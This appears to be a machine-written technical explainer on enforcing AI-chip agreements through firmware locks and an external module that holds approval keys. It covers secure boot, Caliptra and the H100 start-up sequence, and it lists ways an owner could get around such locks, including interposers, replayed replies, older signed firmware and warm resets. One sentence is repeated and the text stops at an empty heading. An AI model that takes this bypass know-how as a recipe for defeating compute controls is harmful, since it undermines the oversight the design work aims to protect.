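# Controlling AI accelerator firmware and secure boot through keys held by an external module

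## What would it mean for an external module to control an accelerator's firmware?

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the large amounts of arithmetic AI models need, mostly multiplying large matrices. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100, are the most common; AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design competing chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, and very few factories can make them. Several proposals for international AI agreements would therefore have states verify or limit what each other's accelerators do.

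One way to enforce such a limit is through firmware, the low-level code that runs on an accelerator's internal control processors. The chip has to load this code every time it starts. If it rejected any firmware that a separate security device, the module, had not approved, whoever set the module's rules could decide whether the chip runs without having anyone on site.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed agreements and found kill-switches in four and licensing through firmware in three. The fallback they consider reliable is cruder. It keeps every accelerator in a monitored facility and, if doubts remain, cuts the power. Cutting the power stops permitted work along with forbidden work, and the monitoring that might avoid a shutdown begins with inspectors on site. A firmware lock might let permitted work continue with fewer inspectors.

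### Why an accelerator cannot compute without firmware

An accelerator's matrix units depend on small processors elsewhere on the chip. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 control cores on each GPU (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host server's driver and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Another family of NVIDIA microcontrollers, called Falcon, handles initialisation, power management and security tasks (Linux kernel documentation, *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*). AMD GPUs similarly have a security processor that validates and loads the firmware of the other blocks, and a separate microcontroller that controls the clocks, voltages and power rails, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

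Without firmware, an accelerator's matrix units are still physically there, but nothing sets up their memory, regulates their power or gives them work from the server. An owner could try to write replacement firmware, but they would have to reverse-engineer a proprietary design and then get the chip to accept the result, which secure boot is designed to prevent.

### Hashes, signatures, encryption and fuses

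A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, such as 384 bits for the common function SHA-384. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. In the RSA scheme, both keys share a large number N, the product of two secret primes. The signer computes s = h^d mod N, where h is the firmware's hash padded to full length and d is the private exponent. Anyone can then use the public exponent e to check that s^e mod N equals h. Computing a valid s without d is infeasible when N is large enough, so a valid signature proves that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file.

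A signature on the firmware's hash alone doesn't show when the module approved it, so an approval that the owner recorded last year would still pass the check today. To prevent this, the chip generates a new random number, called a nonce, for each check. The module signs the nonce together with the firmware's hash, and the chip rejects old replies because they contain the wrong nonce.

Encryption hides a file's contents from anyone without the key, which signing alone does not do. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble the file and restore it. In public-key encryption, anyone can scramble a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can restore it. Encrypting firmware does not guarantee that it is authentic.

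All these checks need a starting point that the owner cannot rewrite. Chips have two such starting points, the boot ROM and fuses. The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs and is fixed in silicon at manufacture. Fuses are bits that the manufacturer, or sometimes a later party, can set once. Petrie and Aarne describe the antifuse type, in which each bit starts out disconnected and a high voltage connects it permanently. Fuses can store a key, the hash of a key, or a counter that only goes up. Such a counter can provide rollback protection, in which each firmware release carries a security version number and the chip refuses any release whose number is below the minimum in the fuses.

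Secure boot links these parts in a chain where each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this process for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (the H100 is a Hopper chip). A dedicated security processor starts from boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power. The driver on the server sends it the memory address of the next piece of firmware, along with a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key of about 3,000 bits and a signature. The security processor verifies the signature and starts that firmware, which then authenticates and launches the main firmware of the GPU System Processor.

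The public key in this exchange arrives in the same message as the firmware. In any such scheme, the chip must also compare the key with something it already holds, such as a hash in its fuses. Otherwise an owner could sign their own firmware with their own key and send both. The root of trust is the component that makes the first check and that nothing else checks.

### The owner as the adversary

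Secure boot normally protects a chip's owner against outsiders, such as a thief or someone who plants malicious code. In an arms-control setting, it also restricts the owner, a state or company that keeps the accelerators in its own building, with its own power supply and staff. Other parties, such as a rival state or an international body, want assurance that nobody is using the accelerators for prohibited purposes, such as a training run above an agreed size. An on-site module provides a check on their behalf. It holds keys that the owner does not have and approves firmware only while the agreed conditions hold.

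An external module can work as a remote off-switch only if the chip needs its approval to run and that approval expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and could block a command to stop. The drawback of expiring approval is that a lost connection or a diplomatic dispute over renewal also stops the chip, even if the owner has done nothing wrong.

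This makes the module's design a matter of trust between states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification, with the device locking if the processors' outputs differ. They advise against letting one bloc alone build the processor for the other's chips, since a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let the builder restrict those chips in unexpected ways. Matching processors would remove the need to trust the other side's hardware but, as far as I can tell, would also give each bloc a veto over every chip.

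They would also give each bloc a veto over every chip, since either processor can produce a mismatch.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The idea belongs to a wider family of proposals called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which Petrie and colleagues set out in a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA. A flexHEG has two parts. A guarantee processor, ideally placed between the AI chip and everything it connects to, inspects what goes in and out, signs claims about it and can enforce rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both chips and wipes their secrets, or permanently disables the AI chip, if someone breaks in. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set the rules. The guarantee processor might also block the chip unless it receives a firmware update every three months or so. *Secure, Governable Chips*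 (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had earlier proposed a similar security module that blocks a chip lacking valid, current firmware or a current licence.

A module that controls only firmware can determine whether the chip runs, but it cannot monitor what the chip computes unless the firmware it approves does the monitoring. Its appeal is that it could be added to existing accelerators, and so be available sooner than guarantee hardware built into the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier: one to four years to get into the designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 for the previous generation to fall out of use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also classes hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as plausible but still in need of research.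 Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find added parts easier to separate from the chip than built-in ones. Firmware keys might solve this problem, because the owner gains nothing by detaching the module if the accelerator cannot start without it.

### Three ways to make the chip depend on the module

The most direct design is a co-signature. At power-on, the accelerator checks the vendor's signature on its firmware, then sends the module a nonce and the firmware's hash. If its rules allow the boot, the module signs both. The accelerator runs the firmware only after verifying this second signature against a public key stored in its fuses. An owner with a perfect copy of the vendor's firmware still can't boot it without the module, because each boot needs a signature over a new nonce. The difficulty is that the accelerator's earliest code has to require the co-signature, and that code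 is in the boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture.

Key release instead relies on keeping the firmware secret. The firmware is stored encrypted, and at each start the module supplies the decryption key, itself encrypted so that only that accelerator can read it. Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar scheme, in which the key comes from physical properties of the enclosure and breaking the enclosure destroys it. They doubt that this would hold against a sophisticated adversary. The owner needs to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock every device, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. The harm from a leak depends on whether the accelerator will run an unencrypted copy.

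In the remaining design, the start-up process stays as it is, and the vendor writes the dependence on the module into the firmware. The vendor-signed code sends the module a nonce, requests permission, and does no useful work without a valid reply. It can repeat the request every hour, whereas a check made only at start-up cannot stop a chip that is already running. Petrie and Aarne think such firmware may be possible on existing accelerators, with a manufacturer or regulator giving occasional authorisation, an arrangement usually called offline licensing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, agree that some mechanisms may need only software or firmware changes that build on features such as secure boot. But the accelerator itself will still start any vendor-signed firmware that fits the chip and passes its version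 check, including a release from before the permission check existed.

An agreement could combine these designs, for example by encrypting firmware that also needs a co-signature. Under co-signature, the owner must defeat the chip's own check. Under key release, the owner must defeat the secrecy of a file, and when the firmware checks for permission, the vendor's control over its signed releases.

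### Catching a bypass or preventing it

Whether this is secure enough depends on what the other parties want from it. They may be content to detect a bypass afterwards, in which case the hardware has to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. Inspectors can then check a random sample of the accelerators. If an owner has altered a tenth of them and inspectors examine 50, the chance that they pick no altered one is 0.9^50, or about one in 200. This assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip and that the owner has not withdrawn the altered ones from the sample. Petrie and Aarne expect cheats to report some devices as lost.

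Detection deters a covert adversary that wants to keep looking compliant. It does little against a state that openly leaves the agreement, because the other parties already know. To bind that state, the module has to prevent unauthorised use when it is attempted, which requires protections that either withstand attack or disable the accelerator before the attacker gets past them. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evidence, on the model of International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, and that seems right for verification. But a firmware lock is also meant to keep the chips from running without permission in the future.

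The owner to plan for is therefore a state with unlimited time and physical access to the accelerators and the module. It can open them, rewire the boards, vary the voltage, record and replay every message between accelerator and module, and destroy hundreds of chips to learn how the rest work. Its intelligence services can try to steal keys or recruit a vendor's employees. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists in a covert effort and thousands of technical experts in an open one. The state is assumed to be unable to break sound cryptography by calculation or manufacture equally good accelerators of its own. If it could make such accelerators, it would hardly need to attack the module.

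Ansari argues that a state laboratory can edit the circuits of individual chips, but that doing so to thousands is economically implausible. This holds for the most delicate methods, which tie up rare equipment, but is less reassuring for simpler ones. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and if a bypass took one technician one day per chip, 200 technicians could unlock that many chips in 80 working days. If the bypass is a file, such as a signed firmware image without the permission check, the owner can copy it to every accelerator that accepts it without this labour.

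## What must the accelerator check for itself?

The vendor's ordinary firmware is the easiest bypass file for the owner to get, because it comes with every accelerator. It also carries a genuine signature. If the chip will start on that file alone, the owner can leave the module out, however secure the module is.

### Why the decisive check has to be on the die

An accelerator's behavior at power-on depends on its circuits, boot ROM and fuses, and on what arrives through its pins. The owner controls everything that arrives through the pins, including power, the clock, the reset signal and all data from flash memory or the server. The module can affect the chip only through the same pins, so the owner can imitate any module signal they can copy or work out.

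If the chip runs any image that has a valid vendor signature and a recent enough version number, the owner can bypass the module. The owner can copy an image from one board's flash memory or from an update package and send it to the chip directly. The signature is still valid because it covers only the image's contents, not how the image reached the chip. Making the module harder to open or giving it longer keys would not prevent this.

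The rule therefore needs a second condition that only the module can satisfy, such as a signature made with a key the owner does not have. The accelerator's own die has to test that condition, in code or circuits the owner cannot replace, before it executes any firmware the owner could have chosen. If the server's driver did the test, the owner could rewrite the driver, and if another chip on the board did it and sent the result to the accelerator, the owner could send a passing result instead.

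The accelerator must also reject replayed replies from the module. A chip with the same fuses and inputs does the same thing every time, so an owner who records everything that crosses the pins during one permitted start can play it back to start the chip again, unless something inside the chip has changed. That change can be a new nonce or a permanent record of the replies the chip has accepted. It is also needed when the module releases a key to the accelerator, because the owner could otherwise send the same encrypted key at every start.

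### Modules that control only reset or flash memory

The accelerator's owner can bypass a module that controls only the chip's reset signal or power supply, although this design would be much cheaper than changing the chip. The module could hold the accelerator in reset, a state in which its processors do nothing, until the rules allow a start. But the reset signal is a voltage on a pin, so a technician can cut the copper track from the module and connect the pin to the voltage that means "run". The chip cannot detect who set that voltage. If the module switches the power supply instead, the owner can connect another supply.

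The module could instead control the flash memory that holds the firmware. Many chips read this memory over a serial connection called SPI. The module can sit on that connection, check the image and pass it on only when its rules permit. The owner could get around this control by soldering on a second flash chip with a copy of the image, or by splicing an interposer into the connection, a small circuit that can send one image to the module and another to the accelerator.

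The specification for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source root of trust that designers build into their own chips, places detection on the die partly because of interposers. It warns that a physical attacker with reasonable skill can use interposers to bypass a separate root of trust. Keeping the image secret inside the module doesn't help if the accelerator receives it unencrypted, because the owner can record it in transit.

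These modules are still somewhat useful for verification, because a cut track or an extra flash chip leaves traces that inspectors might find. Once a state openly leaves the agreement, the modules only delay it for as long as it takes to solder around them. A tamper-resistant enclosure around the module, the tracks and the accelerator would make this rewiring much harder, but most of the protection would then come from the enclosure.

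### What each design needs on the die

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) listed the hardware features that an accelerator needs before firmware can enforce licences. Petrie rated two as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and non-volatile memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Petrie rated attestation, duplicate usage meters and tamper protection as medium in importance. Control through an external module requires somewhat more features, and the requirements depend on whether the design uses co-signature, key release or a permission check written into the firmware.

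| Feature on the die | Co-signature | Key release | Permission check in firmware | What the owner can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM that makes the first check | Must demand the module's signature and the vendor's | Must demand the vendor's signature and reject unencrypted images | Must demand the vendor's signature | Run their own code, or vendor firmware with no module attached |
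| Key hashes in fuses | Vendor's and module's | Vendor's | Vendor's; the module's public key can be in the signed firmware | Sign firmware or approvals with their own key |
| Unalterable device identity | A fixed number that each approval names | A secret key that only this chip holds | A fixed number that each approval names | Use one module or licence for thousands of chips; under key release, obtain the firmware key |
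| Random number generator | Needed for the nonce | Needed for the nonce | Needed, unless the chip records used licences | Replay an old reply |
| Memory that nobody can reset to an earlier state | Minimum firmware version | Minimum firmware version | Minimum firmware version, and used licences if there is no nonce | Return to older firmware, or reuse a licence |
| Control over every firmware-loading path | Needed | Needed | Needed | Load firmware by a path that lacks the check |
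| Refusal to run on any error | No start without a valid signature | No start without the key | No useful work without valid permission | Unplug the module or corrupt its reply, and carry on |

The accelerator must also check that each approval names the device identity stored in its own fuses. A nonce already prevents the owner from using one chip's approval on another, because each chip generates a different number. But without the identity check, the owner could forward requests from thousands of unregistered accelerators to a single module, which would answer each one. When every approval names a particular chip, the module can keep a list of the chips it may approve.

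The random number generator also has to keep working while the owner interferes with it. Someone who can force the generator to repeat itself, perhaps by cooling the chip or altering its voltage, can make it produce an old nonce again and replay the old reply. Caliptra's boot ROM tests for this kind of failure. Under the default setting in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, the test fails if a source produces the same bit 41 times in a row, which a fair source would almost never do.

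As an alternative to a nonce, Petrie proposes recording used licences in fuses, where the owner can't erase them. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, which limits how many licences it can record. If each licence uses one bit and 100 are free, a chip with a five-year life can accept a new licence about every 18 days. Longer licences would use fewer fuses, but they would let an accelerator run for longer after the other parties have withdrawn permission. If the chip has no secure memory, Petrie suggests that it send the regulator a request at each start containing random data, which serves as a nonce.

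### What the Open Compute Project and NIST require

Much of this list is ordinary good practice for data-centre hardware. The Open Compute Project is an industry group that publishes shared designs and requirements for servers. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot* sets out its rules for devices that run firmware, including accelerators. The first boot stage must be immutable, for example a boot ROM, and must authenticate the next stage at every boot or reload, using a public key, or a hash of one, that no changeable code can affect. No unauthenticated code may run before this check, and recovery paths must verify signatures too. The device must also protect against rollback, and voltage manipulation or altered fuses must not be able to defeat the check.

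The match is weaker for randomness. Kelly sets quality standards for random numbers and keys but lets a separate security device generate them, so an accelerator can comply without being able to produce its own nonce.

Under Kelly's rules on errors, a failed check must not leave the device inoperable or halt it indefinitely. This is compatible with the last row of the table because the device keeps looking for a valid image and runs nothing else until it finds one. An accelerator waiting for its module could do the same, so a broken cable or a late approval would not make an expensive chip permanently unusable.

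The main conflict between Kelly's requirements and arms control is over who holds the keys. Kelly writes for cloud companies that want to control the hardware they have bought, and therefore requires secure boot to permit a complete transfer of control. The customer's keys should replace the manufacturer's or, on a chip that requires two signatures, take precedence over them. Manufacturers must not keep master unlock keys. In an arms-control setting, however, the customer is the adversary, and an owner who could install new keys could remove the lock. Kelly also requires that it be possible to fill a device's key slots so that nobody can add another key. This would help a treaty body, which would want to fill and close the slots before the owner took delivery.

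The American standards agency NIST covers similar topics in Regenscheid (2018), *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193). The guidelines aim to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from them. Regenscheid's 2017 draft lists graphics processing units among the devices whose firmware needs this protection, and notes that one system may contain tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware.

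CHIPS Alliance lists the NIST requirements that Caliptra is meant to meet, and three of them would also be useful for a module-based lock. Every security mechanism must rest on a root of trust, the device must treat whatever the host's software sends it as untrusted, and the update mechanism must be able to block a return to a vulnerable version.

NIST wrote other parts with a different attacker in mind. The root of trust has to withstand tampering by software on the host processor, which is a much weaker test than physical tampering by a state. The rule on updating stored keys is looser still, because it makes an exception for someone who is unambiguously present at the machine and using a secure local procedure. That exception is sensible for a company repairing its own servers, but here the lock has to stop the person at the machine.

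### What Caliptra provides

Caliptra comes closer because it is an actual design that a chip-maker can put on the die. Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD back it, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the circuit description for version 2.1 in October of that year. Slides for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describe it as a block to build into data-centre chips such as CPUs, GPUs and storage drives. According to the specification, it should take up less than one square millimetre of a large chip.

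Caliptra has its own microcontroller and boot ROM. When firmware arrives, the ROM first hashes the accompanying list of vendor keys and compares the result with the hash in its fuses. It checks that the key in use is on the list and not revoked, then verifies the signatures on a header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which contains the hashes of the two firmware images, so the header's signatures cover every byte of both images. The ROM also checks that the firmware's security version number is no lower than the minimum in the fuses. It can require an owner's signature in addition to the vendor's, and this is the feature most relevant to an external module.

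These checks cover Caliptra's own firmware. Protection for the rest of the accelerator's firmware depends on how the designer has connected Caliptra. In what CHIPS Alliance calls passive mode, Caliptra records hashes of the other firmware and signs reports of them, while the accelerator's own ROM and firmware decide what runs. Kelly calls this recording measured boot, in which a verifier can judge the hashes, but normally only after the code has run. In subsystem mode, Caliptra also authenticates a list of permitted firmware for the other processors and sets a signal when an image passes. The designer can use that signal to keep a processor stopped until its image passes, but is responsible for the wiring outside the Caliptra subsystem. A GPU could therefore contain Caliptra and still have no hardware that stops its main processors from running unapproved firmware.

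Such a system needs little permanent storage, as the fuse map shows. CHIPS Alliance has marked the map as due for an update, but most of its sizes also appear in the ROM specification.

| Fuse field | Bits | When it is set | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique device secret (seed) | 512 | At manufacture | Source of the chip's identity keys |
| Field entropy | 256 | By the owner | Renews the identity in case someone stole the factory secret |
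| Vendor key hash | 384 | At manufacture | Identifies the permitted vendor keys |
| Owner key hash | 384 | After manufacture | Identifies the permitted owner keys |
| Vendor key revocation | 40 | After manufacture | Disables individual vendor keys |
| Post-quantum key type | 2 | After manufacture | Selects a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers |
| Minimum firmware version | 128 | After manufacture | Rollback protection for Caliptra's firmware |
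| Older version field | 32 | After manufacture | Due for removal |
| Firmware-list version limits | 136 | After manufacture | Rollback protection for the list covering other processors |
| Rollback protection off | 1 | Either | Disables the version check on Caliptra's firmware |
| Identity certificate data | 768 (352 used) | At manufacture | Details for the chip's certificates |
| Certificate authority identifier | 128 (none used) | At manufacture | Spare space for the vendor |
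| Life-cycle state | 2 | At manufacture | Marks a chip as unprovisioned, in manufacture or in production |
| Chip revision | 16 | At manufacture | Distinguishes versions of the silicon |
| Factory debug token hash | 512 | At manufacture | Controls diagnostic access during manufacture |
| Storage encryption seed | 256 | After manufacture | Used for self-encrypting drives |

The fuse fields add up to 3,557 bits, or about 445 bytes, and Caliptra doesn't use 544 of those bits. No field is meant for a module or for counting licences. The owner key hash field is the closest match for the module's key, and it is blank until someone programs it. CHIPS Alliance tells chip-makers to require authorisation for programming fuses after manufacture but leaves the method to them. A lock would depend heavily on that method, because an owner who could write to the fuses freely might put their own key in the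 blank field or set the single bit that turns off rollback protection.

The device identity is better protected. The 512-bit seed is stored scrambled, and only Caliptra's hardware has the key to unscramble it. At a cold start, the hardware unscrambles the seed to recover the secret, the ROM derives the identity keys from it, and Caliptra then erases the secret. Firmware never has access to it. Caliptra also has its own random number generator. In passive mode, a designer can feed in numbers from another source, but CHIPS Alliance discourages this for production chips.

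The ROM already implements most of the exchange that a co-signature would need. To unlock debugging on a production chip, it sends out the device's identity and a 48-byte random number, and accepts only a signed reply that contains both. It does not require such a reply before a normal boot.

### Loading paths, errors and physical attack

Caliptra can receive firmware through an internal mailbox or a recovery interface, and it can replace running firmware without a full restart. Each of these paths needs the same check. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the replacement path of the version 2.1 ROM. An attacker who had already compromised a companion controller could change the firmware after the ROM verified it but before the ROM loaded it. Attestation would still report the hash of the genuine image, so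 a remote inspector would not detect the change. CHIPS Alliance can correct the ROM code for future chips, but the ROM in existing chips cannot be changed.

Another gap arises when the chip restarts without losing power. In this warm reset, the chip's memory keeps its contents, and Caliptra's ROM reuses the firmware already there without validating it again. This saves time and is safe against ordinary attackers, because the firmware passed its check at the cold start. But if the external module gives permission only at cold start, an owner can avoid asking for permission again by keeping the power on.

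If firmware fails its check at a cold start, Caliptra reports a fatal error, clears the secrets in its key store and needs a reset. If Caliptra fails later, while the accelerator is running normally, CHIPS Alliance does not require the rest of the chip to respond at once. Cloud companies do not want a fault in a security block to stop a customer's job. A lock would need the chip to stop by default when Caliptra fails, perhaps after a short grace period. Otherwise, an owner could let the chip start properly and then disable the part that enforces the permission.

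CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra includes attackers who vary the voltage, heat or cool the chip, or apply electromagnetic pulses from outside, but excludes attacks that open the package. The specification also doesn't cover physical design countermeasures, integration by the chip factory, testing after manufacture, or certification. Two accelerators that both contain Caliptra could therefore differ a good deal in how well they resist attacks by a state laboratory, and the other parties to an agreement would have to examine the finished chips to find out.

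### What firmware can add later

A firmware update can add the permission check. Petrie would store the regulator's public key inside the firmware file, where the vendor's signature protects it from replacement. The firmware would count clock cycles and halt the chip when the licence ran out. An update can also raise the minimum firmware version recorded in the fuses, if the chip already has rollback protection. If the chip has unused secure memory but no identity, Petrie suggests generating a random identity and storing it there. New firmware can also tighten the checks on any loading path that runs through firmware.

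An ordinary firmware update can't change the boot ROM, so if an existing ROM doesn't require a second signature, or accepts unencrypted images, it will continue to do so. The update also can't change any loading path that the ROM handles alone. Firmware can't add fuses or a physical source of randomness either. It could try to collect random numbers from small timing differences between clocks, but the owner controls the voltage, the temperature and possibly one of the clocks.

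Some chips may have options that their makers built in but never turned on. If the ROM already looks for a second key hash in the fuses, programming that hash can activate the check years after manufacture, without new silicon. Kelly bans only unauthenticated ROM patches, so on a chip that supports authenticated patches, the vendor might be able to add a step to the start-up code. The patch would have to be permanent, because the owner could leave out a patch that was loaded from a file at each start.

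Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust firmware version might take about six months to develop, and that it might take two to four years before new chips could include a more secure hardware version. Both versions could use the same licence format, so regulators could start with firmware on accelerators that already have the necessary features and keep the same approval process when the new chips arrived.

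## How do current AI accelerators start, and what does their external security chip control?

Some NVIDIA accelerators already have a separate security chip on the same board that checks firmware before the GPU starts. This chip is the closest existing equivalent to the external module, and a treaty body might hope to put its own device in the same position. The amount of control this would give the treaty body depends on which firmware passes through the external chip and what the GPU checks itself.

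NVIDIA has published only parts of the start-up process, and researchers at IBM and Ohio State University have tried to fill in the rest. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed how an H100 starts, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) revised the account. The researchers were studying confidential computing, a mode that protects a cloud customer's data from whoever runs the server. They altered NVIDIA's open-source driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, then compared the records with NVIDIA's patents and talks. The records showed what the driver sent to the H100, but the firmware inside the chip is closed, so parts of their account are conjecture.

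### The start-up sequence on Hopper and Blackwell

On boards that have an external security chip, that chip starts first. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) follows, then the GPU System Processor (GSP), and last a security engine called SEC2, which decrypts and verifies data in confidential mode. The FSP, GSP and SEC2 are small processors on the H100's die. This startup order comes from a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, whose answers Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer. The engineer calls the external chip the CEC EROT (external root of trust), and Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736.

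The external chip reads the FSP's firmware from flash memory on the board, verifies it and loads it into the FSP. The FSP's boot ROM then verifies the firmware again. After that, the FSP waits for the server. The driver polls a register until the FSP is ready, then sends it the message described earlier, so that it can load a small program called the first mutable code. "Mutable" means that NVIDIA can update the program, which it cannot do with the boot ROM.

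The FSP copies the first mutable code from the server's memory, verifies its signature and starts it. That code sets aside enough GPU memory for the GSP's main firmware, copies the firmware in and verifies it, and only then points the GSP to the first instruction. The GSP then starts SEC2.

| Component | Where its code comes from | What verifies the code | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| External chip (some boards) | Its own boot ROM, then firmware in flash | Probably its own boot ROM | Inference from NVIDIA's documents |
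| FSP | Boot ROM on the die, then firmware in the board's flash | The external chip, if there is one, and the FSP's boot ROM | NVIDIA engineer |
| First mutable code | The driver's files on the server | The FSP | Driver code and Linux documentation |
| GSP's main firmware | The driver's files on the server | The first mutable code | Driver code and Linux documentation |
| SEC2 | Unknown | Probably the GSP | The engineer gives the order; the check is conjecture |

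According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and once the firmware is loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. These GPUs therefore have a boot ROM that enforces the vendor's signature, which every firmware lock design needs. None of these accounts describes a second signature from another party.

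### What the server's owner supplies and can change

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, not from the board's flash. Gu and colleagues found the first mutable code as a prebuilt binary in the driver's source code, and the main firmware as a file that the driver installs on the server. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a set of slides from NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), likewise lists the firmware in the board's memory chip separately from the code in the driver package when it covers what an H100 can attest.

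A module in the external chip's place would therefore never handle the GSP's firmware, which manages the GPU while it works, so it could not inspect that firmware or choose its version. The owner chooses the version by installing a particular driver, although the GPU still rejects firmware without NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA could therefore add a permission check to the GSP's firmware in an ordinary driver release, without changing the flash, but an owner might avoid the check by keeping an older driver.

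The owner can also read and change some of the GPU's settings, which NVIDIA calls knobs, by sending requests to the FSP. The knobs include memory error correction, confidential mode and the configuration of NVLink, the connection between GPUs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value that applies from the next start. A knob could in principle make the GPU require the module's approval, but the documentation does not list one, and it would do little to constrain an owner who could switch it off again.

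Confidential mode would be useful to a lock because it hides most of the GPU's control registers from the server. Gu and colleagues read all of an H100's 16-megabyte register window, about 4.2 million locations. The share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA has not published what most of those registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ones still readable are harmless.

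But the owner decides whether to use the mode, which exists to protect customers who rent the GPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe how the server's operator selects it by writing to the board's memory chip and resetting the GPU. The attestation report records the setting, so a customer can refuse to send data to a GPU in the wrong mode. An owner running their own training job has no customer to check the setting. A lock that depended on hiding registers would need the GPU to hide them at every start, whatever the owner preferred.

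### How the older Ampere GPUs start

Ampere GPUs such as the A100, the generation before Hopper, have no FSP and a more complicated start-up. The driver extracts code from the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware in flash, and loads a program called Booter onto SEC2. SEC2's boot ROM verifies Booter, which then verifies and starts the GSP's main firmware. Another signed program, FWSEC, runs on the GSP beforehand to set up a protected memory region and load the code that initialises the device.

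The Linux kernel documentation distinguishes two main levels of trust among these programs. Hardware verifies "heavy secured" code directly, and this code can access almost everything on the chip. "Light secured" code has fewer privileges and depends on a heavy secured program to verify and load it. Booter is heavy secured, and the GSP's main firmware is light secured. To load SEC2's long-term firmware once the GPU is running, the GSP has to stop its own firmware, run a heavy secured program that does the loading, and then resume.

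Hopper and Blackwell replace most of this with the single message to the FSP. That should make a lock easier to design, because all later firmware must pass through one processor in the documented sequence. On Ampere, the server can load heavy secured programs onto several processors and have the hardware verify each one. So if NVIDIA added a permission check to Booter, it would also have to ensure that no other signed program could start the GSP without that check. This is an inference from the sequence, and no source describes an attempt to build such a lock.

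*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* lists the security features by GPU generation. Volta's V100 already authenticated its firmware. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and protection against induced faults. Hopper added the on-die root of trust and measured boot. Ampere also has boot ROM that verifies code, so NVIDIA seems to use "on-die root of trust" to mean the dedicated FSP.

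The V100's method was weaker in one respect. NVIDIA says it used AES, a symmetric cipher, so the chip needed a secret key for the check. Anyone who extracted a key shared by many chips could probably forge firmware for all of them. The slides by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list public-key authentication, which needs no such secret on the chip, among Hopper's features.

### What remains uncertain about SEC2

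Public information is scarcest for SEC2. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they did not know how NVIDIA supplies or updates SEC2's firmware, but speculated that NVIDIA signs the image and the GSP verifies it with a public key, perhaps one in the chip's fuses. In 2026 they reported only the forum's statement that the GSP starts SEC2, because the hand-over happens inside the GPU, where the driver cannot observe it.

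They also noticed that the driver's code suggests SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, in a process similar to the one that uses the FSP. But the Linux kernel documentation describes a start-up for Hopper and Blackwell that doesn't use SEC2. Both may be right if Blackwell chips differ in how they start. In *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a small desktop machine with a Blackwell GPU posted an error log in which "SEC2 secure boot partition timed out" appeared at every start. The server-class B200 may well use the FSP while the desktop chip uses SEC2, but one user's log is weak evidence about a whole product line. If some chips could start either way, a lock would have to cover both routes.

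The sources also differ on which processor signs the GPU's attestation reports. It is SEC2 in NVIDIA's patents, the FSP in a conference talk, and part of the GSP's firmware in the forum answers. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference between SEC2 and the FSP doesn't matter for security, because a cloud customer has to trust both anyway. But it could matter to someone designing a lock, because the module's approval has to name a particular chip, and the processor that checks the approval needs reliable access to that chip's identity.

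### Why there are two checks on the same firmware

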